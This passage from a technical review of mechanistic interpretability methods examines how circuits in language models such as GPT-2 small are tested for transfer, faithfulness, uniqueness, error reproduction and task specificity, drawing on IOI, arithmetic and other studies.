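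These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was always one of the last three. By then, the stream at the last position probably contains the answer. Swapping it would work even if two different mechanisms had produced that answer, so the result is weak evidence about the earlier steps. Those steps differ in at least one way, because the models reach their final answer later for rare words than for common ones.

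The replication on subject–verb agreement used prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Across the three bands that Makou and colleagues could match for word length, the ratio of gains was 94–99%. Only one of the five models had a significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But every prompt used the same template, so the evidence covers only changes in the nouns.

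### The same accuracy on different prompts

Two circuits can have the same accuracy and get different prompts right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on 82% of prompts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was close to 0 for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands.

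Mahale (2026) uses kappa in *Explanation Multiplicity* to challenge the idea that such circuits are interchangeable. He or she searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings and kept 7,561 results. The median pair shared 4% of its edges, and kappa was 0.015. A third of the circuits had only ten edges and were right about half the time, so many of them hardly perform the task. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

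This is a good reason not to infer from equal accuracy that circuits are equivalent, but it isn't evidence of several mechanisms. The full model gets nearly all of these prompts right, so a circuit's errors mostly come from what the search removed. Two incomplete circuits for the same mechanism could easily fail on different prompts.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections the researcher leaves intact. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit carry their normal activations. In source-level evaluation, if a component has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, all its outgoing edges carry their normal activations, including those the search rejected.

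In an invented model, component A reads the input and passes information to components B and C. B adds 2 to the logit difference and C adds 3, but each adds nothing if it gets corrupted information from A. The hypothetical circuit contains every edge except the one from A to C.

| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level | Source-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → A | Yes | Normal | Normal |
| A → B | Yes | Normal | Normal |
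| A → C | No | Corrupted | Normal |
| B → output | Yes | Normal | Normal |
| C → output | Yes | Normal | Normal |
| **Logit difference** | | **2** | **5** |

The full model's logit difference is 5, so the circuit recovers 40% of it at edge level. It recovers 100% at source level because the source-level test restores the missing edge.

Makou and colleagues found the largest effect in the universal core of their largest model. The core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The largest model's core includes at least one edge from most of the components that matter, so the source-level test restores nearly everything that the intersection had removed.

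The complete circuits in the four larger models already averaged 88–96% at edge level, which leaves little room for inflation, so we can't conclude that published scores are typically 85 points too high. Comparisons between circuits are a bigger problem. Two circuits with the same components but different edges can become identical at source level, and they will then appear to transfer perfectly whether or not their edges have the same function.

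### How many circuits can one model have?

Researchers can count every circuit in a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to each circuit's neurons in every way that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

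They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer alternative interpretations.

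Different explanations don't always conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that descriptions of the same circuit at different levels of detail can all be faithful. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed, so most of their explanations do conflict.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but one can search for alternatives. Chen and colleagues did this by penalising a search for reusing edges from an earlier result. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. The two shared only 96 edges, but each got every prompt right with all other edges set to zero. Over 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

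Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, but their own figures cast some doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the second circuit works only when much of the model is inactive. In both cases, the second circuit can't take over from the first as a complete mechanism. The search also rewards circuits for getting the right answer, whether or not they get it the way the full model does.

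Another possibility is that the alternatives are parts of one larger mechanism. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they have when the question asks only for the country, which usually changed the preferred answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

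The neurons' effects mostly added up, so two subsets could each push the model past the point where its answer changed without being separate mechanisms. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and so was close to that point, but in 4 of 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

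### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their findings, which is that an explanation can be useful without being the only valid one. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. Similarly, if a circuit lets someone predict what a model will do, or reliably change it, it may not matter that another circuit exists.

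This is reasonable as long as the researcher tests the intended use. A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour and still be useless for removing it. In the example with A and B, ablating A changes nothing.

Uniqueness also matters when an explanation serves as evidence about a system, because an auditor who sees only one circuit cannot tell whether other circuits would support a different explanation. Mahale turned each IOI circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers. Differences in circuit size explain some of this disagreement, but even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers were most important.

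### Why transfer failed elsewhere

Rai and colleagues found that most pairs of task variants failed to transfer in at least one direction. This is compatible with the copying results, because Makou and colleagues changed only the words in a fixed pattern, not the rule or the positions. Changing the order of a sentence or the item a question is about can change what the model has to do.

The two studies also judge transfer differently. In a separate check, Makou and colleagues removed the ten filler words from the copying prompts and found a new circuit in the 160-million-parameter model. It was right on 82.7% of the short prompts and 80.4% of the standard ones. They count this as successful transfer because the circuit kept 97% of its accuracy. Rai and colleagues instead compare a transferred circuit with the target's own circuit. The circuit found on the standard prompts was right on 92.4%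 of them, so by this measure the new circuit falls 12 points short. There is no shortfall in the other direction, so this would probably count as one-way transfer.

The same is true of some frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits for the two more common bands score 71.7% on the two rarer bands, while the rarer bands' own circuits average about 83%. Makou and colleagues explain this gap by noting that the circuits for common words are smaller. In the agreement replication, circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which fits their explanation.

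### A procedure for deciding

Before deciding between one mechanism and two, a researcher should:

1. Repeat the extraction on at least three new sets of prompts per condition, and keep the edges that most runs select. Makou and colleagues recommend five sets for models with a billion parameters or more. If circuits from different conditions overlap as much as circuits from the same condition, there is no structural difference to explain.
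2. Test every circuit on every condition at edge level, and compare it with the circuits found on that condition. A failure is informative only if the circuits work on their own prompts and repeated extractions transfer to each other. The paper should also give the smallest difference that the test could detect.
3. Swap activations between conditions at the layers where the intermediate steps happen, before the answer is present.

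The results then support different conclusions:

| Transfer | Swapping intermediate activations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Works both ways | Works | One mechanism, as far as the tests can detect |
| Works both ways | Fails | Shared components that may carry different information |
| Works one way | Works or fails | Undecided until both circuits prove reasonably complete |
| Fails both ways | Works | Different routes that share an intermediate result |
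| Fails both ways | Fails | Two mechanisms |

The copying results most plausibly reflect one mechanism, although the swaps were made too late in the model to complete the third step. The failed transfers between names and letters in IOI suggest two mechanisms, but establishing this still requires repeated extractions and swaps of intermediate activations.

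## Checking what the circuit predicts about success and failure

Good evidence that a model uses one mechanism for a set of prompts doesn't show that researchers have described the mechanism correctly. A useful description implies which prompts the model will get right and wrong, and researchers can check this by running the model. Under the proposed IOI algorithm, for example, GPT-2 small finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other, so it should fail when both names occur twice.

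When Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model, it made many more errors but was still usually right. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand how the model processes them. They didn't run the circuit itself on the prompts, but Nainani and colleagues did two years later.

### Prompts that should break the IOI algorithm

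Nainani and colleagues wrote two variants of the usual prompt and generated 200 prompts for each. The scores below are average logit differences, and faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the model's.

| Variant | Example | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | The base prompt with "Mary was happy" added before John gives the drink | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
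| TripleIO | The DoubleIO prompt with "Mary sat on a bench" also added before John gives the drink | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On DoubleIO, the algorithm drops every repeated name and has nothing left to output. On TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues reason that it should suppress "Mary", the name repeated most often, and wrongly output "John". Both predictions were wrong. The model still preferred "Mary" on DoubleIO, although a logit difference of 2.118 corresponds to odds of only about 8 to 1, compared with 33 to 1 on the base prompts. The circuit's performance barely dropped, so it outperformed the model on both variants. The algorithm therefore predicts failure and the circuit predicts easy success, while the model's performance is in between.

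Other circuits also outperform their models. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m. The circuit handles one kind of garden-path sentence, which at first suggests a wrong reading. The circuit for a related kind scored 0.20. Summary scores can hide this problem. MIB has two, which *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also uses, and only the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 counts faithfulness above 1 as an error.

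### How the ablation gives away the answer

The IOI circuit does well on DoubleIO because of how researchers test it. The prompt mentions John, Mary, Mary and John, in that order, and the effect develops as follows (head 3.0 means head 0 in layer 3):

1. In the full model, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads can respond to both repetitions, at the second "Mary" and at the second "John".
2. The published circuit keeps these heads only at the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. At the second "Mary", averages replace their output.
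3. Duplicate Token head 3.0 treats the two repetitions about equally in the full model but favours "John" in the circuit. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same change.
4. S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model. In the circuit, "John" gets more than twice as much attention as "Mary".
5. The Name Movers therefore turn away from "John" and copy "Mary".

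A researcher has to know which name is the wrong answer to decide which position to keep, so the ablation gives the circuit part of the solution. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject. The effect doesn't show up on the original prompts, because they contain no second repetition to remove. It also explains why the circuit does as well with three mentions of Mary as with one.

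### What the shared heads explain

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts to see how the full model handles them. The same 26 heads mattered. To make the circuit match the model better, they restored ten edges that carry information from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads, which increased the circuit from 110 edges to 120. TripleIO needed another ten for the third "Mary".

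The original circuit has an edge overlap of 92% (110/120) with the DoubleIO circuit and 85% (110/130) with the TripleIO circuit. Both of those circuits were built by adding edges to the original without removing any, so the overlap doesn't show whether a search from scratch would find the same edges.

The new edges make the circuit worse at the task, as they should, because they let it suppress "Mary" as well as "John". The circuit's logit difference falls to 1.621 on DoubleIO and 0.974 on TripleIO, or 77% and 79% of the model's. On TripleIO, the circuit now matches the model much better than before. On DoubleIO, the improvement is small, since the old circuit was 0.60 too high and the new one is 0.50 too low.

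The reuse of all 26 heads is good evidence that GPT-2 small relies on the same components for all three kinds of prompt. But the three-step algorithm still doesn't account for prompts that repeat both names. On those prompts, the S-Inhibition heads receive two competing signals, and the algorithm doesn't specify which one takes precedence.

Nainani and colleagues partly explained this. The model does better when Mary is the first person mentioned, and Previous Token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour the second "John" even in the full model, and it is unclear why. "John" is always the last name in these prompts, so the heads might favour the most recent repetition. A prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John looked for Mary. Then he gave a drink to" could test this, because both names occur twice and "Mary" comes last.

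### Whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes

A circuit's predictions can also fail on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 standard IOI prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then tested whether several circuits preferred the same name as the model, scoring the model's errors separately from 10,000 prompts it got right. These are the results with averages as replacement values:

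| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Edge Pruning trains an on–off gate for each edge. Like the other two automated methods, it was used to find a circuit that matched the model's output probabilities, whether or not the model was right.

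Picking one of the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors, and all four circuits reproduce fewer than that. They mostly give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one, so they leave out whatever causes its errors. Average scores can't reveal this, because the model errs on less than 1% of the prompts.

One possible explanation is that the model only narrowly preferred its wrong answers, so any small disturbance could reverse them. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model preferred by about the same margin. The published circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. Narrow margins explained much more of the gap on multiple-choice science questions. There, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 54.9% of the errors and 80.0% of all correct answers, but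 only 46.7% of the correct answers with equally narrow margins.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers, either. Gemma-2 2B wrongly answered 38% of the science questions used for one search, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

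Some circuits do reproduce errors about as well as successes. In one task, a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates. A circuit found with EAP-IG gave the same answer as the model in 69.4% of the cases the model got wrong and 65.6% of the cases it got right. This is more balanced than the IOI results, but the circuit fails to reproduce about a third of the model's answers in each group.

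### What the missing heads contribute

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that cause the IOI errors the published circuit doesn't reproduce. They added attention heads to the circuit at 63 combinations of head and position, then tested it on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on errors to 41% at most. Biasing the output towards the repeated name raised it to 20%, so the added heads do more than make the circuit generally worse.

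Many of the errors depended on which object was being given. In the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the test with the output of the S-Inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences which name the model suppresses, although the three-step algorithm doesn't include objects.

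Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found an even larger effect of the object. On 300 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small failed 93.3% of the time when the object was "the keys" and 7.5% of the time with seven other objects. But they counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so some failures may be continuations such as "the", which would mean the model wasn't expecting a name. The IOI circuit was never meant to explain whether the model expects a name.

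They also show how easily one can misread the cause of a failure. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that GPT-2 small was confusing two kinds of key. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In five runs with different random prompts, "the keys" always caused many failures, but this feature was the one most strongly associated with failure in only one run.

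### A circuit that predicted new failures

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a more successful prediction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, then pruned each model to the smallest set of parts that could do a given task. One task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested inside another.

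In this circuit, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method can fail on long lists because the same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one.

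Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would make this mistake on long nested lists, and it did. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Those models may count brackets in the same way, or long lists may be hard for small models. The evidence is stronger for the model Gao and colleagues studied, because its errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal.

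However, the same pruning method can find circuits that don't reflect what the model does. It looks for any small set of parts that gives the right answers once everything else is frozen, and the full model may never use those parts in that way. A later replication with models trained on simple English stories showed this with a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts.

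The replication also tested predictions on new prompts. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed on them by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, many of the circuits were almost always wrong, incorrectly predicting failure for the full model, which still got 81% right.

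This replication set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, so the replication may exaggerate how often their circuits have the problem. Gao and colleagues write that their ablation is an imperfect test. They recommend a variant of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

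### From numerals to number words

Researchers can also test whether a model's use of a circuit predicts its accuracy. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

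They paired each problem with a version in which the signs were reversed, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. Most searches look for components that favour the correct answer, which makes little sense when a model is usually wrong. De Varda and colleagues used the model's own answers instead. If $\hat y$ is its answer to the original problem $x$ and $\hat y'$ is its answer to the reversed problem $x'$, its preference on a prompt $z$ is

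$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z)$$

They rescaled this preference to a metric $M$ that is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the reversed one. Then they estimated how much each MLP neuron at the end of the prompt contributes to it, and called the top 1% on numerals the numeric circuit $S$. A problem's loading measures how much it engages that circuit:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{u \in S} \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big)\,\nabla_u M$$

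Here $a_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, and the gradient is taken on the reversed prompt. Because only the signs change, the numeric circuit can't show how the model reads the numbers.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
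| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The overlap is a Jaccard index. Since the circuits for each format are the same size, 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit are also in the numeric one. Formats with more overlap are easier for models, and models with more overlap tend to be more accurate. But the correlations across models are based on a sample of only 13. The 95% confidence interval for the Italian correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the result neither establishes a relationship nor shows that Italian is different. Better models might also have more overlap and higher accuracy for some other reason.

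The results for individual problems avoid that difficulty because they compare problems within one model. De Varda and colleagues also checked these results with actual patching. They inserted the numeric circuit's activations from the original problem into the reversed one and measured how far the model's preference moved back. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the effect was larger on problems that the model got right, and the relationship was significant in 32. Random neurons from the same layers predicted correctness much less well.

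As de Varda and colleagues point out, this still doesn't establish what the circuit computes. Their further tests on Llama-3.1 8B also show that the predictions don't depend on using numerals. When they used samples with 80% correct answers in every format, a circuit from any format predicted correctness in every other. The strongest predictions were from one number-word format to another, with correlations of up to 0.53. All the formats may share arithmetic computations, but the three number-word formats may also share ways of reading number words.

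### Why a missing circuit is more informative

The models almost always failed on problems that barely engaged the numeric circuit. They did better on problems that engaged it strongly but still made many mistakes, as one would expect if the circuit performs one necessary step of several. To solve "forty-four plus twenty-two", a model has to read the words, calculate and write the answer in words. It will almost certainly fail without the calculation, but it can calculate correctly and still go wrong at another step.

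Suppose a model solves 60% of problems that engage the circuit and 2% of those that don't. Someone who predicts failure whenever the circuit is inactive will be right 98% of the time, but someone who predicts success whenever it is active will be right only 60% of the time. Failure is also easier to predict when overall accuracy is low. If a model gets 6.8% of Italian problems right, someone can predict failure every time and be right 93.2% of the time without looking inside the model.

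If the only goal is to predict errors, a simpler measure may be enough. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with answer entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English and entropy explained 11.9%, but entropy explained more in Spanish (20.4% versus 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% versus 6.0%). Loading still added some information beyond entropy in each language, and it did at least as well as classifiers trained on numeric problems to predict correctness.

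A more detailed account of the mechanism can predict correctness better than confidence can. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model had correctly computed an intermediate value that a known algorithm requires. For IOI, this value is the position of the right name. They took the model's internal representation of that position from a new prompt and inserted it into prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the output changed as it should under the algorithm, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

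The test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so always predicting failure would not help. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary IOI prompts, the circuit-based method scored 0.999 and the model's confidence scored 0.935. The score for confidence fell to 0.77 when the names were in a different language and to 0.65 when the templates were reworded. Across five tasks, the circuit-based method scored best in eight of ten settings with changed prompts.

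The advantage depends on a good description of the mechanism. Researchers know little about how the model answers the multiple-choice questions in a broad knowledge test, and there the method on ordinary prompts did slightly worse than confidence. De Varda and colleagues measured only whether certain neurons contributed, which may be why entropy often predicted errors better than their circuit did.

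### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether a model's circuit stays the same across different parts of a task. Sun gives every edge a score instead of deciding which edges belong to the circuit. For a subtask $s$, the score of edge $e$ is

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[L(M_{-e}) - L(M)\big]$$

where $L$ is the performance metric, $M$ the full model and $M_{-e}$ the model with that edge ablated. Stability is the average rank correlation between the scores for pairs of subtasks. It is high when the same edges are the most important ones throughout the task. If a researcher divides the task in several ways, the lowest average counts.

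Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. In Gemma-2 2B, the scores formed about five groups. Problems with a much longer first number were in a different group from those with a much longer second number. Since order doesn't matter in addition, Sun expected the model to be inconsistent here. When adding a six-digit and a two-digit number, Gemma was indeed right 70% of the time if the longer number came first and 47% if it came second.

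But a difference in circuits didn't always mean a difference in accuracy. With eight-digit and three-digit numbers, Gemma was right 34% of the time in one order and 33% in the other, although the two orders again belonged to different groups. Changing the length or order of the numbers also changes the digits' positions, so the important edges could change even if the model used the same procedure. Sun acknowledges that the scores don't detect such similarities between procedures.

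Circuit stability isn't always desirable for logical expressions. In expressions containing only "not", "True" and "False", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its performance by 40%. Once an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so Sun expected a good model to use different circuits. The circuits did differ, and performance held steady. Different circuits predicted failure in the first case but accompanied success in the second, so circuit stability is informative only if the researcher already knows which changes to a prompt should matter.

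## Testing whether the circuit is specific to its task

Ablating all of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks after the first layer leaves the model unable to do indirect object identification (IOI). The blocks are necessary for the task, but the model probably couldn't do much else without them either. Calling a set of components "the IOI circuit" implies that they matter more to IOI than to other tasks, and experiments on IOI prompts alone can't show that.

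Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its causal role is what it actually does. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that depend on this one, so the effect doesn't show that the region itself produces the song. Ablating an MLP block can similarly break a task through the context distortion that Geng and colleagues describe.

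### Reasoning backwards from a component

Brain-imaging researchers often infer a mental process from activity in a region that other studies have linked to it. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls this reverse inference. In one of its examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum when rats were suckling pups than when rats had received cocaine. Because other studies had linked the striatum to reward, they concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

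The conclusion follows only if nothing except reward activates the striatum. Otherwise the activity is at most evidence for reward, and its strength depends on how often other processes activate the same region. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For circuits, let $T$ mean that a task involves the construct of interest and $C$ that a certain component is in the task's circuit. Then

$$P(T \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(C \mid T)\,P(T) + P(C \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

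Suppose 20% of the tasks that a researcher studies involve arithmetic. One MLP block appears in 90% of the circuits for those tasks and in 80% of the circuits for all other tasks. If the block turns up in the circuit for a new task, the probability that the task involves arithmetic is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.22$$

Finding the block barely changes the initial probability of 20%. If the block appeared in only 5% of the other circuits, the probability would be 82%. Someone who studied only arithmetic couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the block is in 90% of arithmetic circuits in both.

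Poldrack estimated these quantities for Broca's area, a region often associated with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. If someone starts with a 50% probability that a comparison involves language, activity in the region raises it to 69%. The result depended on the size of the region he examined. Activity in a cube 4 mm wide multiplied the odds of language by 4.5, but in a cube 40 mm wide it multiplied them by only 1.7. Circuit researchers have a similar choice between examining whole MLP blocks and the thousands of neurons inside them.

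### Consistency and specificity across six tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how selective circuits are. They used two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, all with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on six tasks:

| Task | What the model does | How the corrupted prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Completes "Compute: 47 + 63 =" | Another problem |
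| Boolean Logic | Completes "Evaluate: true and (false or true) =" | One change that reverses the answer |
| IOI | Names the recipient | The two names change roles |
| CopyColors | Picks the option that gives an object's colour | The options are in another order |
| ARC Easy | Answers multiple-choice science questions | The options are in another order |
| ARC Challenge | Answers harder science questions | The options are in another order |

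For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of whole components, and ran both versions with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a modified signal designed to approximate real patching more closely.

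Consistency is the extent to which the same components recur across prompts. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $n$ is the number of prompts, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 62 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 89%.

To measure necessity, Li and Subramani set the whole circuit to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so they compared the result with a random control, a set of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from outside the circuit:

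$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}$$

The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the other five circuits. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when the researcher ablates the circuit for task $B$. Then

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

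If ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 80 percentage points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by an average of 75, the gap is 5 points. The addition circuit is then clearly necessary for addition but hardly specific to it.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
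| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but not specific, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. The results were similar when Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. The small gap for components under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three, it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

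### What the component circuits have in common

Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, they make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads. One attends mostly to a marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they are contributing nothing. Another attends to the tokens the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.

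These shared blocks probably do work that every task needs, such as turning words into a form that later layers can use. But the circuits' size also limits how specific they can be. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 components, so the top 10% has room for nearly all of its 26 MLP blocks. The circuits for any two tasks then have to overlap, and ablating either one removes most of the model's MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

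The same problem affects the random control. The EAP-IG addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the control, so the control cannot have the same composition as the circuit. Removing the control that was used instead probably did less damage. The necessity score may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads.

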